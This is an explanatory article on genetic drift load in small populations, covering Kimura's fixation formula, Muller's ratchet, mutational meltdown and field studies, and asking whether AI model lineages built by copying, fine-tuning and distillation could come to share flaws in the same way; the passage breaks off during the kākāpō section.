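# Genetic drift in small populations as a model of how AI systems come to share flaws

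## What is drift load, and what is claimed about AI?

Drift load is the loss of average fitness in a population when chance spreads harmful gene variants to every member. The concept comes from population genetics, the study of how gene variants become more or less common. Drift load matters mainly in small populations, where chance can outweigh natural selection. Some researchers have begun to describe AI models in the same terms. Developers copy existing models, adjust them and train new ones on their output, so a small number of originals now supply a very large number of systems. If the comparison with genetics holds, a flaw could spread to all of those systems without anyone wanting it, because they come from so few sources.

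### The genetic terms

A gene occupies a particular place in the genome, called its locus, and the alternative versions of the gene are called alleles. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) uses the example of Mendel's pea plants, which had white or violet flowers depending on the alleles they inherited. New alleles arise by mutation, when a cell miscopies its DNA or something damages the DNA. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so a population of N animals has 2N copies, and a new mutation starts in only one of them.

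Fitness is an individual's ability to reproduce, given its genes. The selection coefficient, written s, is the proportional change in fitness that a variant causes, and it is negative for a harmful variant. If s is −0.01, animals with two copies of the variant leave an average of 99 offspring for every 100 that other animals leave. Robinson, Kyriazis and colleagues (2023), in *Deleterious Variation in Natural Populations and Implications for Conservation Genetics*, report that about a fifth of the mutations that alter a human protein are nearly neutral, with s above −0.001, and about 17% have s below −0.01. The rest lie in between, and very few new mutations help. Most new mutations are therefore mildly harmful, and drift load builds up from them.

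Selection tends to make harmful variants rarer. Variants also become more or less common by chance, because each generation is a finite sample of the last. This random change is called genetic drift. A variant reaches fixation when no alternatives to it remain in the population.

### The Wright-Fisher model

The standard model of drift goes back to Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of population genetics. Its simplest form assumes no mutation, no selection, a constant population size, and generations that do not overlap. Tran, Hofrichter and Jost (2012), in *An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model*, describe reproduction as random sampling with replacement. Each gene copy in the new generation is a duplicate of one picked at random from the old generation, and the original is put back before the next pick, so some old copies leave several descendants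 and others leave none.

Five animals carry ten copies of a gene. If three copies are type A and seven are type B, each copy picked for the next generation has a 30% chance of being A. The chance that the next generation has exactly j copies of A is C(10, j) × 0.3^j × 0.7^(10−j), where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of ten.

| Copies of A in the next generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
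|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.8% | 12.1% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

The average of this distribution is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the expected frequency of A is unchanged, but exactly three copies turn up only about a quarter of the time. If the draw gives five, the next round starts from 50% and has an average of five, and nothing pulls the count back towards three. Crutchfield and Whalen compare the process to flipping a biased coin several times, resetting the bias to match the share of heads, and flipping again.

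The count can keep changing until it reaches zero or ten. It then stays there, because only B or only A is left to copy. With these starting numbers, this takes about a dozen generations on average, and the average time grows in proportion to the size of the population.

The expected frequency of A is 0.3 in every future generation. In the distant future, practically every such population will be either all A or all B, so the average can be 0.3 only if three in ten populations are all A. A neutral variant (one with s = 0) therefore reaches fixation with a probability equal to its starting frequency. Out of a thousand populations like this one, about 300 would end up all A and about 700 all B. Tran and colleagues derive the same rule from the equation for the whole process.

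Rare variants are the most likely to be lost to drift. In *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024) give the chance that an allele of frequency p disappears in a single generation as (1 − p)^(2N). This is 2.8% for the three copies of A, as shown in the table, and 35% for an allele with one copy among the ten. A harmful variant is less likely to become fixed than a neutral one, but it still can, and Kimura's formula gives the probability in terms of s and the population size.

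### Effective population size

Effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually smaller than the head count because real populations breed less evenly than the idealised one. In a herd of 99 cows and one bull, for example, the bull supplies half the gene copies in the next generation. Wright's formula for unequal numbers of females and males, Ne = 4NfNm / (Nf + Nm), gives the herd an effective size of 4 × 99 × 1 / 100, or just under four.

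The example is extreme. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, points out that the sex ratio has to be very uneven to reduce Ne much. At nine to one, Ne is still 36% of the head count. Uneven family sizes usually have a larger effect. If the variance in the number of offspring is four times the mean, Ne drops to 40% of the head count even with equal numbers of each sex.

Estimates of the typical gap between Ne and the head count differ. Whitlock and Bürger (2004), in *Fixation of New Mutations in Small Populations*, cite a 1995 review in which Ne was often a tenth of the head count or less. Waples objects to a method behind some of the older low figures, which divided a harmonic mean, which small values dominate, by an arithmetic mean. This lowered the ratio whenever population size fluctuated. Allendorf and colleagues cite a newer survey of more than 200 species, in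 which the mean ratio was about 0.35 and marine fishes were far below that.

Ne predicts how fast a population loses heterozygosity, the chance that two gene copies picked at random differ, but it does not predict how many rare alleles survive. In simulations by Allendorf and colleagues, a population with 99 females and one male kept more of its alleles than one with two females and two males, although Ne is about four in both. The larger population kept more because 99 females can carry many rare alleles between them.

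### Drift load

Whitlock and Bürger define drift load as the reduction in fitness that results when drift fixes harmful mutations. If a variant with s = −0.01 drifts to fixation, every animal has 99% of the fitness it would otherwise have had. Ten such variants at ten loci, if their effects multiply, reduce fitness to about 90% of that level. Selection among the animals cannot restore the lost fitness, because they all carry the same ten variants. Recovery requires a beneficial mutation or an immigrant with the better allele.

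Robinson and colleagues give the general formula for genetic load as L = (w_max − w̄) / w_max, where w̄ is the population's mean fitness and w_max is the fitness of a population free of harmful mutations. In the example, L is about 0.10. No real population is free of harmful mutations, so w_max is hypothetical, and Whitlock and Bürger advise caution with the concept of genetic load for much the same reason.

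Robinson and colleagues also use "drift load" more broadly than Whitlock and Bürger do, to include mildly harmful variants that drift has made more common but that have not yet spread to the whole population. The narrower meaning is the useful one for a claim about universal flaws, and it distinguishes drift load from two other burdens.

Large populations also carry many harmful variants, most of them rare, because mutation keeps supplying new ones while selection removes old ones. The resulting loss of fitness is called mutation load. Every species has it, whereas drift load is important only in relatively small populations.

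Inbreeding depression is a loss of fitness in the offspring of relatives. Many harmful variants are recessive, meaning one normal copy of the gene hides most of the damage. Relatives often carry the same hidden variant, so their offspring may inherit it from both parents even when it is rare in the population.

*The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load* (Stewart, Morris and colleagues, 2017) explains that inbreeding load and drift load are also measured differently. To measure inbreeding depression, a biologist compares the offspring of relatives with the offspring of random matings in the same population. That comparison would miss drift load, because both groups carry the fixed variants. To estimate drift load, the biologist has to cross two populations and see whether the mixed offspring do better than offspring from within one of them. Even this tends to underestimate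 the load, because the other population has harmful variants of its own. The same mutations can cause both loads, because inbreeding load turns into drift load as a population loses its variation.

### The claim about AI

Most large AI models start with pretraining, which means training a new network on a very large body of text or other data until it has general abilities. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further. A model lineage is a chain or tree of models linked by copied weights, fine-tuning, distillation, or merging, which usually means averaging the weights of several models. The fleet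 is all the deployed systems under discussion, whether exact copies of one model or its descendants.

With those terms, the claim that drift load explains shared flaws in AI comes down to four premises:

1. Training data are finite, and chance in what they happen to contain changes which behaviours survive from one model to the next.
2. Developers' tests are too weak to remove some flaws.
3. A few lineages supply a large number of deployed systems.
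4. Once a behaviour has disappeared from every system, or spread to every system, the change is hard to reverse.

The argument needs all four. If developers' tests caught everything harmful, drift would affect only differences that do not matter. If deployed systems came from many independent lineages, each lineage might pick up its own flaws, but there would be no reason for the flaws to match. If chance played no part, deployed systems could still share a flaw, because every copy of a defective model has the same defect. That would be inheritance without drift, which is the most obvious rival explanation.

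The role of chance has been studied the longest. In 2012, Crutchfield and Whalen treated chains of learners as a form of drift. Each learner estimates a model from samples that its teacher produced, then generates new samples for its own student, as in the game of Telephone. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the idea to public text that AI systems both write and learn from. A word's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, but a word of frequency p is missing from a fresh batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. This is Allendorf and colleagues' formula for losing an allele, with words in place of gene copies. A word with a frequency of one in ten thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of ten thousand words. Riis proves that the simplest text models match the Wright-Fisher model exactly.

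*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) notes that the public repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, and that most models in such repositories descend from a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Research on AI supply chains and on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, raises a similar concern without using genetics. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which studies supply chains, warns that biases or vulnerabilities in a single model or dataset may spread through a whole ecosystem. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem of monoculture in 2021, and in 2022 Bommasani and colleagues introduced a way to measure how often systems built from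 shared components reject the same people.

Raghavan has since become more cautious. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) write that nobody should be convinced that monoculture is bad "just by a quick analogy with agriculture", where a single pest can ruin a uniform crop. An analogy with small animal populations deserves the same suspicion until someone has checked it part by part.

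Gilestro also supports the idea that losses are hard to reverse. If each model learns from a single parent and lineages never mix, a capability that every model has lost is lost permanently, because none can pass it on. How far this applies to AI depends on what survives outside the fleet, since developers may still have an old checkpoint or the original data.

This literature offers less support for the claim that developers' tests are weak, and without that weakness there is drift but no drift load. Gilestro's table of correspondences between population genetics and AI has eleven rows, including drift, immigration and selection, but none for drift load. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) cites a paper by Whitlock on drift load alongside papers on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and later quality. Citing the two together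 does not show that AI systems accumulate harmful behaviours as small populations accumulate harmful alleles. The full claim combines several lines of work, most of which address only part of it, and is not any one author's established theory.

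## Do small populations fix harmful alleles whatever they cost?

No, a small population often fixes slightly harmful mutations but almost never fixes very harmful ones. A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 shows how the line between the two depends on population size.

### Kimura's formula

A neutral variant reaches fixation with a probability equal to its starting frequency, which is 1/(2N) for a new mutation among N animals. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, extended this rule to variants that selection favours or opposes. If the animals mate at random and Ne equals N, a new mutation reaches fixation with probability

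P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Kimura counts s per gene copy, so an animal with two copies has a fitness of 1 + 2s. By this count, a mutation that leaves animals with two copies 99 offspring for every 100 has an s of −0.005, where the earlier definition gave −0.01. From here on, "cost" means the loss of fitness from one copy.

Kimura derives the formula by treating the frequency of a variant, x, as changing smoothly over time. In each generation, selection shifts x by s × x(1 − x) on average, and drift scatters it around that average with a variance of x(1 − x)/(2N). A variant that starts at frequency p reaches 100% with probability P = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)). For a single new copy, p is 1/(2N), so the exponent in the numerator becomes −2s. The 4Ns in the denominator measures how strong selection is relative to drift.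 As s approaches zero, P approaches the neutral value of 1/(2N).

| Population size | Cost per copy | Chance that a new mutation reaches fixation | Share of the neutral chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 1 in 100 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1 in 111 | 90% |
| 50 | 1% | 1 in 316 | 32% |
| 50 | 10% | 1 in 2.2 billion | less than one ten-millionth |
| 500 | 1% | 1 in 24 billion | about 4 in 100 million |

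In a population of 50, selection barely affects whether a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% becomes fixed. A mutation that reduces fitness by 1% is still about a third as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, and one that reduces it by 10% has practically no chance. In a population of 500, even the 1% mutation has practically no chance. It harms each carrier equally in both populations, but drift moves its frequency much less in the larger one, so selection has time to remove it.

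The last column is the right one for comparing population sizes. A population of 500 produces ten times as many new mutations as a population of 50, but each neutral one has a tenth of the chance of fixation, so both populations fix neutral mutations at the same rate. A harmful mutation's chance of fixation, as a share of the neutral chance, is very nearly S/(e^S − 1), where S is 4Ne times the reduction in fitness. The 10% mutation among 50 animals and the 1% mutation among 500 both have an S of 20, so their shares are almost the same.

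S depends on Ne, not the head count. The herd of 99 cows and one bull has an Ne of just under four, so a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% is about 92% as likely to become fixed there as a neutral one. In a herd of 50 cows and 50 bulls that breed evenly, it would be about 7% as likely.

Small populations also fix fewer beneficial mutations. Under Kimura's formula, a beneficial mutation in a very large population has about a 2s chance of becoming fixed, where s is its selective advantage, so a mutation with a 1% advantage is lost about 98 times out of 100. Its chance of becoming fixed among 50 animals is similar, at 2.3%, but 50 animals produce far fewer such mutations.

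Selection itself can be erratic, as it might be in AI if developers' tests are noisy. Kimura considers a variant whose selection coefficient, s, changes at random from one generation to the next. In one example, the variant's average advantage is a tenth of the variance of s, and it starts at a frequency of 1%. Its chance of fixation is about 3%, even in a very large population, where a steady advantage would make fixation almost certain.

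### Which mutations do the most damage?

Whitlock and Bürger call a mutation nearly neutral if it reduces fitness by a fraction, s, below about 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. This threshold is 1% for an Ne of 50 and 0.1% for an Ne of 500. Drift gives way to selection gradually as s rises past it. According to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection determines a mutation's fate when Ne times s is far above 10, drift does when it is far below 1, and both matter in between.

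Kimura proposed in 1968 that most evolutionary change at the molecular level comes from drift fixing neutral mutations. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta extended this idea to slightly harmful mutations, as *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* recounts. Whether these mutations behave as neutral depends on the effective population size (Ne), so Ohta's theory predicts that smaller populations will accumulate more of them. Biologists have since tested this prediction in many species.

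A mutation that costs almost nothing does little damage even if it becomes fixed, and a very costly one hardly ever becomes fixed. The worst mutations in total should therefore lie somewhere in the middle, and Kimura's formula shows where. Suppose that each gene copy mutates to a harmful version at a rate u per generation. The population then produces 2Nu harmful copies per generation, and each has a chance of about 1/(2N) × S/(e^S − 1) of reaching fixation. Multiplying the two gives a fixation rate of u × S/(e^S − 1). The damage is the fixation rate times the cost, and since the cost is proportional to S, the damage varies as

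S² / (e^S − 1)

This expression is 0.18 when S is 0.2, 0.63 when S is 2, and less than a millionth when S is 20. It peaks at 0.65, when S is about 1.6. The most damaging alleles therefore reduce fitness by about 0.8% per copy in a population of 50 animals, and by about 0.08% in a population of 500. Whitlock and Bürger give the same result as a fitness reduction of 0.4/Ne, and trace it to two 1994 papers, one by Russell Lande and one by Gabriel and Bürger. Ohta and Kimura (1971), in *Genetic Load Due to Mutations with Very Small Effects*, had already reported that mutations with selection coefficients of about 1/Ne can create a considerable load.

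A larger population is therefore safe from the mutations that threaten a small one, but it still fixes milder ones. In nature, the harm mutations do, measured as the reduction in fitness, varies widely, so some usually fall near the worst value. Whitlock and Bürger give an approximation for harm that follows an exponential distribution, in which mild mutations are common and severe ones rare. Fitness then falls by about U/(8Ne²λ) per generation, where U is the number of new harmful mutations per animal and λ is their average harm. With one new mutation per animal and an average harm of 2%, a population with an Ne of 100 loses about 0.06% of its fitness per generation, and one with an Ne of 1,000 loses a hundredth of that. These figures are rough, because biologists know little about the true distribution of harm, and mutations near 0.4/Ne may be uncommon.

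Dominance and competition for mates also affect which mutations become fixed. Recessive mutations reach fixation somewhat more often than the formula suggests, though Whitlock and Bürger put the difference at less than tenfold. Selection acts on how an animal compares with its rivals, whereas drift load depends on how many offspring the whole population can produce. A mutation that makes males worse at competing for mates may face strong selection while some males lack it. If it became fixed, all males would be equally handicapped and the females would still mate, so the population might lose nothing from that handicap. But many mutations that reduce productivity also make males worse at competing for mates. Selection then removes these mutations more effectively than their effect on productivity would suggest, which can lower drift load by several orders of magnitude, according to Whitlock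 and Bürger.

### The balance between mutation, selection and drift

In a very large population, a harmful allele settles at the frequency where selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them. If one gene copy in 100,000 mutates to a version that lowers fitness by 1%, that version settles at a frequency of about 0.1%. If it lowers fitness by 10%, it settles at about 0.01%. Average fitness falls by about 0.002% in both cases, because the more harmful version is proportionally rarer. J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of population genetics, derived this result in 1937.

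In a small population, drift can fix the harmful version, and a later back mutation can restore the good version, which can then become fixed. If mutation is rare, the whole population carries the same version most of the time. *Optimal control and the dynamics of ancestral lineages* describes such a population as switching between these two states at rates that follow from Kimura's formula. *The effects of weak selection on neutral diversity at linked sites* notes that biologists use the same model to explain why genomes use some DNA triplets more often than others that code for the same amino acid.

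The long-run share of loci in the harmful state follows in three steps:

1. A population with the good version switches to the harmful one at the rate found above, u × S/(e^S − 1).
2. If back mutations arise at a rate v, a population with the harmful version switches back at a rate of v × S/(1 − e^(−S)). This is the same calculation with the sign of s reversed. A back mutation is e^S times as likely to reach fixation as a harmful one.
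3. The share stops changing when switches in the two directions are equally frequent. The harmful share is then 1 / (1 + (v/u)e^S).

Suppose back mutations are a tenth as common as harmful ones, so v/u is 0.1. The average loss of fitness per locus is the harmful allele's average frequency times the fitness lost by carrying two copies.

| Population size | Cost per copy | Share of loci fixed for the harmful version | Average loss of fitness per locus |
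|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 89% | 0.18% |
| 50 | 1% | 57% | 1.15% |
| 50 | 10% | 2 in 100 million | practically none |
| 500 | 1% | 2 in 100 million | practically none |

The 1.15% loss in the second row is more than 500 times the 0.002% loss that the same mutation causes in a very large population. The last two rows count only fixed mutations, so they leave out the small additional loss from rare, unfixed copies.

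Sewall Wright raised the possibility of such a decline in 1931, and Kimura, Takeo Maruyama and James Crow developed the theory in *The mutation load in small populations* (1963). Their analysis also covers variants that are neither fixed nor lost, but these contribute very little in populations of fewer than 10 to 20 animals, which have hardly any variation. Lande found in *Risk of population extinction from fixation of deleterious and reverse mutations* (1998) that the simpler two-state model almost always agrees closely with the full theory. Back mutation shifts the most damaging value of S to about 1.3 if back mutations are as common as harmful ones, 2.2 if they are a tenth as common and 3.6 if they are a hundredth as common.

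With a mutation rate of one in 100,000, the share of harmful loci takes hundreds of thousands of generations to approach the balance, and few populations of 50 animals last that long. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which way a population is heading than for predicting its state at a given date.

### Why mutation has to be biased towards harm

Drift alone does not make harmful alleles more common on average. In a population with 100 loci, each with a harmful version at a frequency of 5%, the average animal carries ten harmful copies. Under drift alone, the harmful version will eventually become fixed at about five of the loci and disappear from the other 95. The average animal will still carry ten harmful copies, two at each of the five loci. If each copy reduces fitness by the same amount whether it occurs singly or in a pair, average fitness will not have changed, although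 part of the loss will now be permanent.

Recessive variants are an exception. If a variant harms only animals that carry two copies, each locus in the example at first affects one animal in 400, but once the harmful variant is fixed at five loci, those five affect every animal. Drift can therefore reduce fitness without new mutations, but only until the existing variation runs out.

Fitness keeps declining only if new mutations keep arising and most of them are harmful. If harmful and beneficial mutations of the same size were equally common, fitness would rise, because beneficial ones reach fixation e^S times as often. In a population of 50 animals, harmful mutations with an effect of 0.1% must outnumber beneficial ones of the same size by more than 1.2 to 1 for fitness to fall. The ratio must exceed about 7 to 1 for an effect of 1%, and 485 million to 1 for an effect of 10%.

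Whitlock, Griswold and Peters (2003), in *Compensating for the meltdown*, explain the bias toward harmful mutations by comparing an organism to a machine. A random change to a working machine is much more likely to damage it than to improve it. Experiments confirm that new mutations reduce fitness on average. Harmful mutations may well outnumber beneficial ones by a thousand to one, which is enough to make fitness decline if the mutations have small effects, but not if they have large ones.

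Because both harmful and beneficial mutations occur, there is a critical effective size at which fitness losses and gains cancel. A population above that size can persist indefinitely, and one below it declines. Whitlock and colleagues put the critical size in the low hundreds for plausible inputs, but they stress that almost no data exist on how common beneficial mutations are or how large their effects are.

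### Compensatory mutation

The bias towards harm also weakens as fitness falls, because a poorly adapted organism is easier to improve than a well-adapted one. A compensatory mutation offsets the effect of an earlier harmful one without reversing it, often at a different locus. Suppose that drift has fixed a mutation that makes all the animals in a population too heavy. Any mutation that makes them lighter is now beneficial. Many loci may influence weight, so compensation can arise in more ways than a back mutation, which has to undo the original change.

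Art Poon and Sarah Otto estimated the effect of this in 2000. They used a model of Fisher's in which an organism has n separate traits, each with an ideal value, and every mutation moves the organism closer to the ideal or further away. The average loss of fitness comes out at about

n / (n + 2Ne)

With ten traits, that load is 9% for an Ne of 50 and 1% for an Ne of 500, and it stays at that level. Whitlock and colleagues explain that close to the ideal, differences in fitness are so small that drift overwhelms selection, while farther away, selection moves the population back toward it. The range where selection is ineffective is wider in smaller populations.

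The formula assumes that fitness falls in a straight line with distance from the ideal, that mutations are as likely to raise a trait as to lower it, that their sizes follow an exponential distribution, and that all traits matter equally. Some of these assumptions make little difference. If fitness follows a bell curve instead, the load is about n/(n + 4Ne), which is lower by less than half. When Whitlock and colleagues simulated traits of very unequal importance, the result hardly changed.

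A more serious assumption is that the organism can compensate for every mutation. Compensation may be impossible for some losses, and back mutation can almost never reverse a large deletion of DNA. Poon and Otto accepted that mutations beyond compensation would still drive a population's fitness down. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous drift load is concerns how common such mutations are, which cannot be determined from the models.

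Compensation can also begin before a harmful mutation is fixed. *From Bad to Good* (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006) simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules that reproduced asexually, and calculated each molecule's fitness from the shape it would fold into. In more than half of the cases where an initially harmful mutation reached fixation, later mutations in the same molecule had made it beneficial. Others spread by drift or by hitchhiking, in which a variant that brings no benefit itself spreads because it shares a genome with a favoured one. Populations with a moderately high mutation rate accumulated more initially harmful mutations than populations with lower rates, but still ended up fitter. The fixation of an initially harmful mutation therefore does not show that drift fixed it, or even that it is still harmful.

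### Muller's ratchet

Populations that reproduce without sex can lose fitness in another way, which biologists call Muller's ratchet after the geneticist Hermann Muller. It works like this:

1. Individuals differ in how many harmful mutations they carry. Selection favours those with the fewest, while new mutations keep pushing their offspring into more heavily loaded groups.
2. The group with the fewest mutations may be very small. In one generation, by chance, all its members may die childless or have only offspring with new mutations, and the group disappears.
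3. Without sex, the remaining individuals cannot combine their genes to recreate it. The group with one more mutation is now the best in the population.
4. The same thing happens to that group, and each such loss is one click of the ratchet.

*The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the number of individuals with no harmful mutations when mutation and selection are in balance. If each of K individuals gets an average of μ new mutations per generation, and every mutation lowers fitness by the same fraction c, that number is K × e^(−μ(1−c)/c). If K is 1,000, μ is 0.1 and c is 2%, about seven individuals are free of mutations, and an unlucky generation could eliminate them. If c is 1%, the expected number is 0.05, so the mutation-free group will soon be gone.

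Sex can restore a good combination of genes that a population has lost. If one parent has a harmful mutation at one locus and the other parent has one at a different locus, some of their offspring can inherit neither. A sexual population therefore loses a good allele permanently only when no animal carries it. Whitlock and Bürger point out that an asexual population can lose its best combination of genes while every good allele in it still exists somewhere. As a result, an asexual population loses fitness much faster than a sexual one of the same size.

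### Mutational meltdown

Most populations can tolerate some loss of fitness, because they produce more offspring than they need to maintain their numbers. Mutational meltdown begins when this surplus is gone. The population shrinks, which makes drift stronger relative to selection, so harmful mutations become fixed more easily and the population shrinks further.

Lansch‐Justen and colleagues divide the process into three phases for an asexual population. In one of their examples, individuals start out with an average of two offspring each and acquire one new mutation per generation with a cost of 0.5%, and the environment can support 1,000 of them. Their formulas imply the following timetable:

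1. The population grows to 1,000 and loses its last mutation-free members after about seven generations.
2. The ratchet then turns while the population stays at 1,000. This continues until the average individual has about 138 mutations and has only one offspring. It takes at least 130 generations, because the average rises by at most one mutation per generation.
3. The population collapses and is extinct about 53 generations later.

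For most of that time, counting the population would reveal no problem. The researchers had in mind viruses exposed to drugs that raise their mutation rate. The model suits animals less well because it leaves out back mutation and assumes that every mutation reduces fitness by the same amount.

Sexual populations can melt down too, through the fixation of one mutation after another. Whitlock and Bürger give the approximate number of generations before deaths outnumber births as

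T = (e^S − 1) × ln(W) / (4 × U × Ne × c²)

where W is the factor by which the population could initially grow in one generation if it had plenty of room. The table assumes a W of two and one new harmful mutation per animal per generation.

| Effective size | Cost per copy | Generations until the population starts to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | about 770 |
| 50 | 1% | about 220 |
| 50 | 10% | about 170 million |
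| 500 | 0.1% | about 2,200 |
| 500 | 1% | about 1.7 billion |

A population of 50 fixes a new mutation that lowers fitness by 1% about once every six generations, and about 35 of these mutations use up its surplus. Mutations that lower fitness by 0.1% are fixed nearly three times as often, but it takes ten times as many to do the same damage. Those that lower it by 10% are no threat, because selection stops nearly all of them. Lansch‐Justen and colleagues likewise found that moderately harmful mutations cause extinction soonest.

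When a population starts to shrink, selection weakens even before the population has become much smaller. Under Whitlock and Bürger's adjustment for this, if a population of 50 shrinks by 0.5% per generation, a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% behaves as if Ne were 25. Its chance of fixation rises from 32% to 58% of a neutral mutation's chance.

The times in the table are pessimistic in one respect because they ignore beneficial, back and compensatory mutations. Lande estimates that populations with an Ne below a few hundred may be at serious risk of extinction within 1,000 to 10,000 generations. Back mutation can lengthen the expected time to extinction tenfold or more, though Lande cautions that the benefit may be small because many mutations are irreversible.

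## What have studies of small populations found?

In laboratory experiments, small populations lose fitness, and the smallest lose it fastest. Wild populations are less predictable. Some that have been small for thousands of years carry fewer harmful variants than related populations that are larger, and low genetic diversity has proved a poor predictor of drift load.

### How a cross reveals drift load

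Biologists estimate drift load by crossing two populations, because each can mask the other's recessive flaws. Suppose drift has fixed a recessive flaw at one locus in population A and at a different locus in population B. The offspring of a mixed pair inherit a good copy at the first locus from the B parent and at the second from the A parent, so neither flaw harms them. This gain in fitness is called heterosis, or hybrid vigour. If mixed offspring average 100 seeds, and offspring of crosses within each population average 80, the gain is (100 − 80)/80, or 25%.

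This method misses flaws that A and B have both fixed, because the mixed offspring still inherit two bad copies. It also misses flaws that are not recessive. When each bad copy does the same damage, mixed offspring have one bad copy at each of two loci instead of two at one locus, so they are no fitter than the average of their parents' populations. They can even be less fit than that average if genes from the two populations work badly together. A large control population kept in the same conditions gives a second standard of comparison.

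### Fruit flies in small populations

In *Inbreeding rate modifies the dynamics of genetic load in small populations* (2012), Pekkala, Knott and colleagues bred a northern fruit fly, *Drosophila littoralis*, for 25 generations. They used flies caught beside a Finnish river to set up 16 populations of five pairs, 12 of 20 pairs and a control of 250 pairs. Every bottle held five pairs, so crowding was the same in every population, and the researchers picked each generation's parents at random. From genetic markers, they estimated effective sizes of about 8, 23 and 342, respectively.

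In the populations of ten flies, the number of offspring fell steeply at first, returned to the control's level in the sixth generation and then declined again. The populations of 40 did not decline substantially until after about generation 21. Accidents destroyed one population of each size. Ten of the 15 remaining smaller populations went extinct, compared with one of the 11 remaining larger ones. The researchers counted a population as extinct when it produced too few flies to start the next generation at full size.

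Populations of ten also become inbred almost three times as fast as populations of 40. When the researchers compared the two sizes at similar levels of inbreeding, three of 16 smaller populations and one of 11 larger ones had died out, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller populations died out sooner, but the experiment does not show that they tolerated less inbreeding.

Pekkala and colleagues attribute the early drop to severe recessive flaws that inbreeding exposed, and the recovery to purging, in which selection removes the exposed flaws. They attribute the later decline to mild flaws that selection failed to remove. This explanation fits the theory, but they inferred it from offspring counts, not genetic data. Their averages also count extinct populations as producing no offspring. Among the surviving populations, offspring counts varied a good deal and fell clearly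 only after about generation 18.

The experiment was also too short to test the slow build-up of new mutations. A new neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes about 4Ne generations on average to do so, or 32 in the smaller populations. Most of the harmful variants that caused the decline were therefore probably present in the founders.

Pekkala, Knott and colleagues (2014) then crossed flies within and between these populations, and added 96 populations of a single pair, in *The effect of inbreeding rate on fitness, inbreeding depression and heterosis*. They measured fitness as the share of eggs that survived to adulthood multiplied by the number of eggs the surviving daughters laid. Crosses between populations of 40 brought no gain in fitness, while crosses between populations of ten brought a clear gain in two of the six generations tested. Crosses between single-pair populations brought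 a clear gain in one of four generations. The gains in the other three were large but uncertain, because few populations were left to cross. About 96% of the single-pair populations died out, but the loss of the weakest did not stop average fitness from falling among those that remained.

Two results complicate this account. Individual fitness in the populations of ten was below the control's throughout, but it did not drop, recover and decline again as the offspring counts had. The gain from crossing these populations also disappeared in later generations, although the populations were still less fit than the control. Purging could explain the lost gain if it had removed the most recessive flaws and left partly recessive ones, which crossing does not detect well. Alternatively, the populations may have diverged so far that their genes no longer worked well together.

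### A plant at the warm edge of its range

Perrier, Keenan and colleagues (2026), in *The legacy of past climate warming*, looked for drift load in *Campanula americana*, a herb that grows from near the Gulf of Mexico to the Great Lakes. Its southern populations live where the species sheltered during the last ice age, and warming since then has made those places less suitable. These populations have low genetic diversity and differ sharply from one another, which biologists usually take as signs of strong drift.

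The researchers crossed 19 populations, from the warm edge to the centre of the range, in 15 pairs. They raised 724 of the offspring and estimated drift load for 11 populations by multiplying the proportion of seeds that germinated by the plants' flower output. They added estimates for eight northern populations from an earlier study. Most populations had some load, but it was lowest at the warm edge and rose almost fivefold towards the north. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it was greatest where small groups of colonists had founded one population after another as the species spread north after the ice age.

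The researchers grew 23 populations in gardens in Florida, South Carolina and Kentucky to see how the southern plants had survived. Southern plants thrived in Florida, where most of the northern populations had a fitness of zero, mainly because the winter was too mild to trigger flowering. Long selection for warm conditions, as well as drift, may explain the southern plants' low diversity, because when a favoured variant spreads to a whole population, nearby variants spread with it and the alternatives disappear. The crosses could have missed flaws that neighbouring southern populations share, although the strong genetic differences between those populations make extensive sharing less likely.

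### The kākāpō and the limits of purging

The kākāpō is a flightless parrot from New Zealand. *Population genomics of the critically endangered kākāpō* (Dussex, van der Valk and colleagues, 2021) compared the genomes of 35 birds from Stewart Island with those of 14 from the mainland, where the species is now extinct. Rising seas cut the island off roughly 10,000 years ago, and its birds had an effective population size of about 300 to 600 for much of the time since. The mainland figure was at least 14,500.

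The island birds were far more inbred but had fewer variants likely to disable a gene, with an average of 17.6 against 34.1 in the mainland birds. These variants also had a lower average frequency on the island. Drift alone would not have changed the average frequency, so Dussex and colleagues think purging is the more likely explanation.

Purging depends on how often animals carry two copies of a recessive variant. In a large population that mates at random, one animal in 10,000 carries two copies of a variant with a frequency of 1%. If every animal were the offspring of a brother and sister, the figure would be about one in 390. Selection can then remove the variant if it is harmful enough to outweigh drift. The table applies the rough threshold from the previous section, 1/(2Ne), to the flies and the parrots. The simulated populations come from Dussex and colleagues' computer models.

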